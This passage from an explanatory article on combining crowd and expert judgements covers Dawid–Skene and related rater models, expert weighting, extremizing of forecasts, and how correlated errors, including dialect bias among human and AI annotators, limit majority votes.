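Bayesian versions prevent this by starting each rater with a prior estimate, which works like a set of imaginary past labels. If the prior is worth ten labels, seven of them correct, a rater who gets three out of three right has an estimated accuracy of 10/13, or 77%. After 300 real labels, the prior has little effect. Li and colleagues found that their own Bayesian model became much more accurate as they increased the prior's weight to about ten imaginary labels per worker, and that further increases made little difference. Some Bayesian models also average over the plausible values of each rater's error rates,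 whereas ordinary EM uses a single best estimate. Others group raters into communities with similar confusion matrices, so the model can use data from similar raters to estimate the error rates of a newcomer with only five labels.

Another remedy is to estimate fewer numbers. The "one-coin" version of the model, described in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), gives each rater a single accuracy for all categories. It is much easier to fit, but it cannot represent the jumpy moderator, whose errors nearly all go one way. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes a compromise: raters partly share a confusion matrix, to stop the original model from fitting accidental patterns in the labels.

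### Difficult items, spammers and classifiers

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that all items in a category are equally hard, which can be unfair to a rater who happens to receive the hardest ones. GLAD, a model that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds a number for each item. For a yes-or-no question, the probability that a rater with ability q answers correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−dq))

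where d is positive and larger for easier items. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when d is 1 but only 62% of the time when d is 0.25. When such a rater makes a mistake on a hard item, the model therefore holds it against them less.

In this formula, a difficult item is one on which people guess, because every rater's accuracy approaches 50% as d shrinks. GLAD therefore cannot represent a misleading item that competent raters usually get wrong. The standard models of educational testing, which Wullschleger and colleagues adapt to crowdsourcing, instead subtract difficulty from ability. Under these models, a rater with an ability of 2 would be right only 27% of the time on an item of difficulty 3. This is more realistic for trick questions, but without gold items, the votes are still the only evidence that a question is a trick.

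Hovy and colleagues introduced MACE in 2013 to handle raters who click through tasks for the money. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true answer or spams, and that spammed answers follow the rater's habits, such as always choosing the first option. Each rater has one number for how often they can be trusted and a few more for what they do when spamming. With ten categories, that makes ten unknowns per rater instead of 90. Because MACE attributes all errors to spamming, it cannot learn that a conscientious rater confuses jazz with blues but never with metal.

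The models so far use only the labels, not the content of the items. In 2010, Raykar and colleagues proposed training a classifier at the same time as estimating the truth and the raters' reliability. The classifier predicts each item's category from its features, such as the words in a post, and this prediction replaces the general share π(c) in the expectation step. The method then uses the resulting probabilities to retrain the classifier and re-estimate the raters' reliability. If an item has only one label, the classifier can draw on similar items that have many. But it can also spread a mistake. If it learns to associate a harmless dialect word with abuse, it will raise the estimated probability of abuse for other posts containing that word.

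### Results against majority vote

Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets of real crowd work. In four of them, workers chose a category for each item, and the table shows the percentage of items that each method labelled correctly.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are two products the same? | 3 | 89.66 | 93.66 |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.31 | 96.00 |
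| How relevant is a document? | 4.9 | 54.19 | 61.30 |
| How adult is a website? | 8.4 | 36.04 | 36.05 |

On the first two tasks, Dawid–Skene removed about 40% of the errors that majority vote made. The product task shows why a confusion matrix can help. Workers need to spot only one difference to see that two products are not the same, but must check every detail to recognise a match, so they are much better at judging pairs that differ. Only about one pair in eight was a match, so a method that always answered "different" would have been 88% accurate. Zheng and colleagues therefore prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of claimed matches that are real with the share of real matches found. Dawid–Skene had an F1 score of 72%, compared with 59% for majority vote.

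The website task shows that the gain can be nil. On document relevance, two other models did worse than majority vote. One, which estimates a single accuracy for each worker, got 48% right, six points lower, and the other, which gives extra weight to prolific workers, got 45%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these models are sensitive to poor workers. A bad starting point also contributed. When the researchers set the first model's initial accuracies from 20 simulated gold items per worker, its score rose to 55%, while Dawid–Skene's hardly changed. Modelling item difficulty brought no clear benefit. In the fifth dataset, where workers gave numerical scores for emotion in a text, the simple mean beat every method that estimated workers' reliability.

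Li and colleagues ran a wider test on 19 datasets, including several of the same ones. Majority vote averaged 82.0% correct, Dawid–Skene 83.1%, GLAD 83.1% and a Bayesian version of Dawid–Skene 83.5%. Seven of the nine existing models averaged slightly higher than majority vote, although the paper's abstract states that most models do worse. The advantage was small and inconsistent, and of the nine, only GLAD's was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers' own Bayesian model also averaged 83.5%, with a more consistent lead across datasets. GLAD took over three hours on the largest dataset, while majority vote took 3.5 seconds.

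Li and colleagues found that confusion matrices worked well when workers behaved very differently from one category to another, as they did when judging facial expressions. The matrices worked poorly when workers had supplied too few labels, or when some categories were too rare to show how workers handled them.

Wullschleger and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2026 on six datasets, three of which Li and colleagues had also used. The F1 scores below are averaged over the categories, and a perfect score is 1.

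| Dataset | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | MACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookalike animals | 5.0 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.823 |
| Music genres | 4.2 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 10 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.922 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
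| Small photographs (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.911 |

Dawid–Skene did best of these four on the lookalike animals, where people confuse particular pairs of species. The gains were largest on music genres, where the vote was right on only 70% of items, although the workers' average accuracy was 73%. That average counts every worker equally, so some of the people who supplied the most labels were probably among the least accurate. The music workers contributed about 67 labels each, fewer than the 90 unknowns in a ten-category confusion matrix. This may be why MACE, which has fewer unknowns per worker, did better than Dawid–Skene.

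With 51 labels per photograph, the majority was almost always right, so the models had nothing to improve. With three labels, Dawid–Skene did slightly but measurably worse than majority vote. Modelling the raters still helped identify which labels to doubt. GLAD chose labels no more accurately than majority vote on that dataset, but its probabilities had a Brier score of 0.131, compared with 0.164 for using the share of votes as a probability (lower is better).

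The case for a model is stronger when some raters are careless. When Wullschleger and colleagues replaced the labels of up to half the animal raters with random ones, the models' lead over majority vote grew with the number of raters affected. A fair-sized panel of uniformly good raters favours majority vote. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines labels from eleven language models by majority vote, citing earlier studies in which the vote beat Dawid–Skene and GLAD for groups of 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators.

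Better labels do not always produce a better AI system. Wullschleger and colleagues also trained classifiers on the combined labels. On the animal, music and film-review datasets, classifiers trained on Dawid–Skene's labels scored one to four F1 points higher than those trained on majority votes, but they scored slightly lower on the other three datasets. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a gain of 1.2 to 1.8 points for one kind of classifier and less than one point for a simpler kind, which could not make use of the cleaner labels. That experiment used simulated raters, so it is weak evidence of how often a real crowd would produce such a gain.

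A project can partly check in advance whether a model is worth using. Purificato and colleagues derived a test that uses estimates of the raters' error rates and of each category's share to determine, with high probability, whether majority vote already matches the best possible rule. However, the main version of the test assumes that all raters have the same confusion matrix, and Dawid and Skene's method helps most when they don't.

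## Weighting and extremizing probability judgements

A label records which answer a rater chose, while a probability also records how confident the rater is. Suppose five raters estimate the probability that a chatbot's answer is correct as 0.45, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.99. A majority vote would reduce these estimates to "correct", because four of the five are above 0.5. To keep the information about confidence, a project needs a rule for averaging probabilities. It can also give some raters more weight, or move the pooled figure closer to 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing.

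### Four ways to average

The mean of the five probabilities is 0.70, and the median is 0.65. Two other rules convert each probability to a different scale, take the mean, and convert the result back.

One of these scales is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. A probability of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39, and 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of 4.60. The raters' log-odds average 1.36, which converts back to a probability of 0.80. The other scale is the probit, the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The probit of 0.5 is 0 and that of 0.99 is 2.33. Averaging the raters' probits and converting back gives a probability of 0.77.

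The rules differ most in how they handle very confident raters, as a small change to the last forecast shows.

| Rule | Fifth rater says 0.99 | Fifth rater says 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean of probits | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Raising the fifth rater's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009, but it multiplies the odds by about ten. Averaging log-odds makes sense if people who say 0.999 know more than people who say 0.99. If they are just careless, the median is safer. Someone who says exactly 1 has infinite log-odds and would override everyone else, so Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, changed forecasts of 0 and 1 to 0.001 and 0.999 before averaging.

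*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared several rules for combining forecasts on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The mean of probabilities had a Brier score of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the mean of log-odds 0.130. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved these scores to 0.122, 0.121 and 0.116 respectively. On these questions, using up-to-date forecasts mattered more than the choice of average.

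### Weighting people by their record

The best-known way to weight experts by performance is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it to study volcanoes, nuclear safety and food poisoning. Experts give three figures for each unknown quantity: a middle estimate, a low figure they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Some of the questions are gold items, although the analyst may learn their answers only later.

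The classical model, described in Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), scores each expert in two ways. The first score, statistical accuracy, is roughly the probability that an expert whose stated ranges were right would do at least this badly by chance. With ten gold items, two or more answers will fall outside a sound expert's 90% ranges about 26% of the time, and seven or more will do so about once in 110,000 times. The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, since otherwise an expert could score well by giving ranges too wide to be wrong. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight.

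The analyst then averages the experts' whole probability distributions, not just their middle estimates. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, while the true number was 200. The median of their pooled distribution was close to 200, even with equal weights. Across 49 studies, averaging the middle estimates typically produced errors 46% larger than pooling distributions with equal weights, and 65% larger than pooling them with performance weights. Most of the gain therefore came from using the experts' uncertainty, and less from weighting the experts.

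Cooke's model scores each expert separately. Budescu and Chen instead measure how much worse the crowd's forecasts would be without each person. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and it happens. The crowd's mean is 0.70, for a Brier score of 0.09. Without the first person, the mean would be 0.60 and the score 0.16, so that person improved the score by 0.07. Without the third, the mean would be 0.85 and the score 0.02, so that person worsened it by about 0.07. The method averages these contributions over many questions, drops everyone whose average is zero or negative, and weights the rest in proportion to their average contributions.

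Contribution weighting gives more weight to people who know what the others do not. Someone who always repeats the average of the others contributes nothing, however accurate that average is. In *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues report that across two years of tournament data, these weights beat both equal weights and weights based on individuals' past scores, although the lead was generally smaller in the second year. The analysis included only forecasters who had answered at least 20 questions.

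### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A drawback of weighting raters by performance is that the project has to estimate the weights from a limited record. Suppose two raters have independent noise with standard deviations of 10 and 12 points and no bias. With equal weights, their average has an expected squared error of 61. The best possible weights, 59% for the better rater and 41% for the other, would reduce this only to 59.

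Now suppose the project estimates the weights from each rater's squared errors on ten gold items. If the noise follows a bell curve, the estimated weights vary so much by chance that the expected squared error rises to about 64, which is worse than with equal weights. The project needs about 28 gold items to match equal weights, and even with 100 it improves on them by only about 2%. With more raters, it has more weights to estimate.

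Weighting helps more when raters differ greatly in skill. If two raters' errors had standard deviations of 5 and 20, equal weights would give a mean squared error of 106, and the best weights would reduce it to 24. Ten gold items would usually be enough to identify the better rater. Cooke's expert panels may be closer to this case. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

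When the same gold items were used to set and test the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of those 33 studies. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the items and tested them on the rest, performance weights did better in 26. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies and found that performance weights did better in 42. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, and found that the differences between experts in the real panels were much larger than chance could plausibly explain.

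Performance-weighted pools scored higher than equally weighted ones in 42 of 49 studies, but the test used the model's own measure of quality, statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness. On new questions, the performance-weighted pools were less statistically accurate, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, and scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges.

Other researchers have been less convinced. Clemen tested 14 older studies by leaving out one question at a time, and performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng (2009) used the same technique in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* and concluded that earlier claims that performance weights were superior no longer held. They questioned whether the gold items were worth the effort.

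Hanea, Burgman and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to yes-or-no tournament questions in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* and found a slight gain that was not statistically significant. The group's members already had good records, so they may have differed too little in skill for weighting to help much. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) review the field in *Aggregating predictions from experts*. They describe the typical advantage of elaborate methods over equal weights as marginal and find no agreement on a best method. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default until a project has long records or clear evidence that its raters differ greatly.

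### The extremizing formula

Reweighting can't move a pooled forecast beyond the most confident person's forecast. Extremizing can. The usual formula takes a pooled probability p and replaces it with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 3, the raters' pooled 0.70 becomes 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or 0.93. The formula raises the odds to the power a. A probability of 0.70 means odds of 2.33 to 1, and cubing them gives 12.7 to 1. When a is 1, the forecast stays the same. Values below 1 move it towards 0.5, and a forecast of exactly 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any a.

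Baron and colleagues give two reasons why a mean of probabilities tends to be too close to 0.5. One is noise near the ends of the scale. If the evidence justifies 0.90, an error can raise a forecast by at most 0.10 but lower it by up to 0.90. Suppose three forecasters should all say 0.90 but make errors of −2, 0 and +2 in log-odds. They say 0.55, 0.90 and 0.985, and the mean is 0.81. The median is still 0.90, and averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability also gives 0.90, so a project could solve this problem by using either method instead.

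Baron and colleagues were therefore puzzled to find that extremizing improved the median as well. They attribute the improvement to hedging. A forecaster whose own evidence points to 0.93 may say 0.70 because other people may have contrary evidence. In their model, hedging multiplies a person's log-odds by a fraction c, so setting a to 1/c reverses it. In this example c is one third, so a = 3 takes 0.70 back to 0.93. Each person may be right to hedge given what they know, even though the group as a whole has enough evidence to be confident.

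They found the best value of a for 80 questions from the first year of the forecasting tournament, separately for people who rated themselves as more and less expert on each question.

| Forecasters | Best a for the mean | Best a for the median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More expert | 2.43 | 1.78 |
| Less expert | 3.08 | 2.34 |

The pattern fits both explanations. The median needs less extremizing because noise near the ends of the scale does not distort it, and experts need less because they presumably think they are missing less information. However, Baron and colleagues chose each value on the same questions they used to measure the improvement, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

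### Why different evidence matters

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar use an example with two coins to show that the forecasts alone don't determine how far to extremize. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, tosses it and gets heads. The probability that it is the two-headed coin is then 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. Suppose that two forecasters both say 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the right pooled answer is also 2/3. If they saw separate tosses of the coin, both heads, the odds double again to 4 to 1, and the pooled answer should be 4/5.

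In the second case, the correct rule is the extremizing formula with a = 2. If five forecasters had each seen a different toss land heads, a would be 5 and the pooled probability would be 32/33, or about 0.97. If all five had watched the same toss, a would be 1. In this example, the exponent a is the number of separate pieces of evidence behind the forecasts.

Real forecasters usually share some evidence and not the rest. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model this with a large pool of evidence, of which each of N forecasters sees an equal amount. Any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. If each sees only a small part of the pool, the best pooled forecast is roughly the mean probit multiplied by

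N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

For ten forecasters, this factor is 10 if they share no evidence, 1.8 if they share half their evidence, and 1.1 if they share 90% of it. Even moderate overlap therefore removes most of the reason to extremize.

### Away from the base rate

The formula moves forecasts away from 0.5, which is the right starting point only for events that happen about half the time. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, consider a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.30. The forecasters evidently have reasons to think rain is more likely than usual, but with a = 2 the formula lowers 0.30 to 0.16, below the usual 20%.

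A better rule moves the forecast away from the base rate, which is how often such events normally happen. The base odds of rain are 1 to 4, and a forecast of 0.30 means odds of 3 to 7, which are 12/7 times as high. If two forecasters each reached 0.30 from separate evidence, the project should multiply the base odds by 12/7 twice, which gives a probability of 0.42.

Satopää and Ungar also proved that any average of calibrated forecasts is too close to the base rate if it gives weight to at least two forecasters who sometimes disagree. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. With more evidence, a calibrated forecaster's forecasts vary more from one question to the next, because the evidence moves them away from the base rate. Forecasts that combined everyone's evidence would therefore vary at least as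 much as the best-informed forecaster's, but averaging reduces variation.

An earlier example shows the problem. The event is that two coin tosses both land heads, and one forecaster knows the result of the first toss while another knows the result of the second. If both tosses land heads, each forecaster says 0.5, so their average is also 0.5, although the event is certain. The usual extremizing formula leaves 0.5 unchanged. A rule that starts from the base rate of 0.25 at least raises the forecast.

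### The case for restraint

Projects usually set a to the value that would have worked best on past questions, which is unreliable when there are few of them. Suppose a crowd always puts 0.70 on the answer it favours, and that answer is right 80% of the time in the long run. The correct a is then 1.6. But on 20 past questions, the favoured answer could easily have been right 14 times or 18 times. The project would set a to 1.0 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

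The best value of a also differs between settings. On the Metaculus questions, Sevilla found it to be between 1.5 and 1.6, about half the highest value in Baron and colleagues' data. With a = 1.5, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.78 instead of 0.93. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

To avoid fitting the extremizing factor to past results, Sevilla tried one that Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived mathematically, which approaches 1.73 for large groups. Neyman describes it as the best choice against an adversary who arranges the forecasters' evidence as unhelpfully as possible, provided that each extra forecaster adds less than the one before. On the Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, it improved the log-odds average's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111, the same score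 as an exponent fitted to the data. Extremizing away from the site's base rate of 36% instead of 50% improved the score further, to 0.106. Sevilla notes that this result relied on hindsight, since the base rate came from the same questions. Neyman also warned that the theory concerned estimates of quantities, not log-odds, and said that projects should ultimately choose the factor from data.

Forecasts need less extremizing when forecasters can see each other's numbers. In the basket example, suppose two forecasters see separate tosses land heads and then tell each other their forecasts. Each now correctly says 4/5. Extremizing with a = 2 would count both tosses twice and give 16/17, or 0.94. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar report that forecasts from teams of the tournament's best forecasters often needed little or no extremizing. This is probably because these forecasters were well informed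 and worked together, so each person's forecast already included much of what the others knew.

Extremizing can also do harm when no evidence is missing. If everyone knows that a weighted coin lands heads 70% of the time, they should all say 0.70. Extremizing that forecast to 0.93 worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26. If the crowd favours the wrong answer, extremizing makes its forecast worse.

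In some cases a project should make the average less extreme. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022) derives the conditions for this. An earlier version, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), includes an example about loans. The default rate is unknown and all rates are equally likely at first, so the base rate for the next loan is 0.5. For an expert who has seen n loans, d of which defaulted, the right forecast for the next one is (d + 1)/(n + 2). One expert has seen two loans default and says 0.75. Another has seen one default and one repaid, and says 0.50. Their average is 0.625.

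If the experts saw four different loans, then three of the four defaulted and the right answer is 4/6, or 0.67, so the project should extremize. But if they had one loan in common, that loan must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. Between them, the experts then saw three loans, two of which defaulted, and the right answer is 3/5, or 0.60. This is closer to the base rate than the average is, because the average counts the shared default twice.

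On several public datasets, Lichtendahl and colleagues found that their method made the average forecast less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. This happened much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it, so such a split is a simple warning sign against extremizing. In the 2017 version, they tested the method only on forecasts from statistical models trained on the same data, and such models may share more evidence than a panel of people does.

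## When raters share an error

The formula b² + σ²/k covers only bias that every rater shares in full and noise that is independent across raters. Many real errors fall between the two. For example, half of a panel may have learned the same rule of thumb, or most of its members may fall for the same trick question. Averaging removes part of such an error, depending on how correlated the raters' errors are.

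### How many raters a panel is worth

Suppose that k raters each have an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

When ρ is 0, this is the familiar σ²/k. Otherwise only the second term shrinks as the panel grows, so the variance never falls below ρσ². Setting the expression equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives the effective number of raters, which is how many independent raters would average out error equally well:

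n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Raters on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent raters never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between raters, however large the panel is. Aksu (2026) points out in *Odds Law* that even at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth only about ten independent voters.

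Arbuzov applies the formula separately to lasting biases and to occasion noise. Twelve evaluators who trained alike might have biases with a correlation of 0.9, while their occasion noise remains independent. Averaging their scores then reduces bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel stays almost as biased as a single member. It cuts the noise, however, to 0.29 (1/√12) of one member's.

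A project can't estimate ρ, the correlation between raters' errors, from their scores alone. Competent raters' scores correlate even when their errors don't, because the scores all depend on the true answers. The project needs items with known answers to measure the errors and how they correlate.

### How a vote can make things worse

Averaging correlated scores leaves a panel no worse than a typical member, but a majority vote can make it much worse on some items. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those items contain a misleading detail. Suppose also that the raters err independently on any one item.

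| Raters voting | Correct on ordinary items | Correct on misleading items | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 79% |
| 9 | 98% | 27% | 84% |
| 25 | over 99% | 15% | 83% |
| 101 | over 99% | 2% | 80% |

A vote of 101 raters raises overall accuracy from 72% to about 80%, but on the one item in five that is misleading, the panel is almost always wrong, while a single rater would be right 40% of the time. Overall accuracy peaks at around a dozen raters. Beyond that, extra raters help little on the ordinary items and make the panel more likely to be wrong on the misleading ones.

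Across all the items, the correlation between one rater being right and another being right is only 0.13, so by the formula for the effective number of raters, 101 raters are equivalent to about seven independent ones. Yet seven independent raters who were each right 72% of the time would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. The effective number measures how much the share of correct votes varies, but not whether that share falls below one half on particular items.

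Aksu proves the general limit, assuming that shared circumstances determine how likely each rater is to be right and that raters err independently given those circumstances. As the panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of circumstances in which each rater is right less than half the time. If a shared difficulty still leaves each rater right more than half the time, the majority only needs more raters to become accurate. If the raters in the example were right on 60% of the misleading items instead of 40%, a majority vote of 101 raters would get 98% of them right.

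Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, so they leaned towards a low price when in doubt. That is reasonable for one person, but a majority vote counts the same knowledge once for every voter.

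### Weighted votes and extremizing

Methods that estimate raters' reliability from their agreement have the same weakness. Suppose five raters judge whether a chatbot's answers are correct, and half of the answers are. Three raters approve any answer that cites a source and reject the rest, which gives the right verdict on 60% of the correct answers and 60% of the incorrect ones. The other two raters check the facts and are each right 90% of the time.

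The three raters who follow the cue always outvote the two who check facts, so a Dawid–Skene model that starts from the majority vote takes the cue as its first estimate of the truth. The three match that estimate on every item, and the two match it on 58% of items. The model therefore gives the three all the weight, and its labels are right on 60% of the items, with probabilities close to 1. A majority vote would produce the same labels, but the model also ranks the two most accurate raters last, so a project that dismissed raters with low estimated accuracy would dismiss them.

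A better starting point might not help. The model assumes that raters err independently, so its best fit to three people who always agree treats their shared answers as the truth. In this example, the five answers to a typical item are about three times as probable under the mistaken solution as under the raters' real error rates. Over a few dozen items, the likelihood overwhelmingly favours the mistaken solution, so collecting more labels from the same five people makes the problem worse.

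Extremizing also amplifies a shared error. Suppose a crowd gives a probability of 0.70 to events that happen only half the time, because everyone has read the same misleading article. The crowd's forecast has an expected squared error of 0.29. Extremizing it to 0.93 raises the error to 0.43. Someone who knew nothing and always said 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

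The best-documented shared error in AI training data concerns African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them. Some of its everyday words are insults in other varieties of English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets. One had about 25,000 tweets, each judged by at least three crowd workers, and the other had about 100,000, each judged by five.

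Pooling these judgements did not remove the bias. The more a tweet's words resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger (0.35). These correlations alone don't prove bias, because the researchers had to assume that tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than tweets in another.

Classifiers trained on the labels copied the raters' bias and amplified it. One wrongly flagged as offensive 46% of the AAE tweets that raters had labeled inoffensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English. According to a summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same pattern in 2019 with classifiers trained on five datasets. A reward model can learn raters' shared preferences in much the same way.

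To test whether the problem lay with the raters, Sap and colleagues collected new judgements of 1,351 tweets, with five raters per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Raters in the first group said an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those who saw the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider race. With "maybe" counted as half a yes, the average was 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in each of the other two.

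The tweets were the same in every condition, so their content cannot explain the difference. The experiment shows that a sentence or two of context can shift a whole panel's labels. It is weaker evidence that the new labels were more accurate, because there was no answer key and some raters, in a group that was three-quarters white, may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

### Panels of AI judges

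Many projects now use language models as raters, and combining several models is cheap. But models learn from much of the same text, and their mistakes overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model scored 0.905, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843.

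The vote still did better than 11 of its 15 members, whose scores averaged 0.75. It scored below the four strongest partly because it counted weak models' answers equally. However, unequal skill explains only a little of the shortfall. If models with these accuracies had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 99% of the time. Instead, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 27 questions, at most three of the 15 models found the right answer, which leaves a vote almost no chance of being right.

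Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. They conclude that the panel collectively knows the answers but that no unsupervised rule can extract them. The 98.4% figure is almost no evidence for the first conclusion, because at least one of fifteen models choosing at random would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The second conclusion goes too far because the researchers tested only majority voting, and a better rule may exist.

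Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared error using 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions, all with known correct verdicts. Li and Hai assume that each judge gives an item a hidden score and approves it if the score passes a cutoff, and they estimate the correlation between judges' hidden scores. The correlation averaged about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. For repeated runs of one model, the median was 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs barely improved results.

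In a simple version of their model, the error rate of a majority vote approaches a floor as the panel grows:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here p is each judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, and Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.6, the error floor is about 14%, so combining an unlimited number of judges would remove less than a third of the errors one judge makes.

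AI judges also have the dialect bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of short texts with the same content, one in standard English and one in AAE. All 19 rated the AAE versions as less professional, and 18 rated them as more toxic. The models came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, so replacing one model with another, or taking a vote among them, would not reliably remove the bias.

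### Recruiting different raters

The most direct remedy for correlated errors is to choose raters who make different mistakes. Lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the effective number of raters in a panel of twelve from 1.1 to 2.8, which hiring more raters from the old pool could never achieve. If the panel votes, the aim is to raise its average accuracy on the misleading items above 50%. Raters in the earlier example were right on 40% of these items. If more than a fifth of the panel were people who are right on 90%, the average would pass 50% and a large panel would vote for the correct answer.

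It is less clear whom to recruit. Hiring more Black raters may not reduce dialect bias, although it is the obvious response. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found no significant difference between how offensive white and Black raters considered posts in African American English (AAE) (d = 0.14, with 641 raters and a small set of posts). In the paper's second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative raters and those with more traditionalist attitudes rated AAE posts as more offensive. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports that Black participants rated the same online comments as more offensive than every other racial group did.

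A demographically mixed panel will therefore produce different labels from a uniform one, but it won't necessarily correct this error. Knowledge of the dialect is probably a better criterion than race. Sap and colleagues (2021) suggest recruiting people who speak AAE, or who understand that its typical words are not toxic in themselves. This works only if the project team already suspects the error, since nobody can screen raters for an unknown misconception.

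### Gold items and models of correlation

Gold items can reveal an error that all the raters share, because each rater is scored against known answers rather than the other raters' answers. Of the five raters judging chatbot answers, the three who follow the cue would each get about 12 of 20 gold items right, and the two who check facts would each get about 18. Starting a Dawid–Skene model from those accuracy rates, and keeping its estimates near them, would prevent it from treating the cue as the truth.

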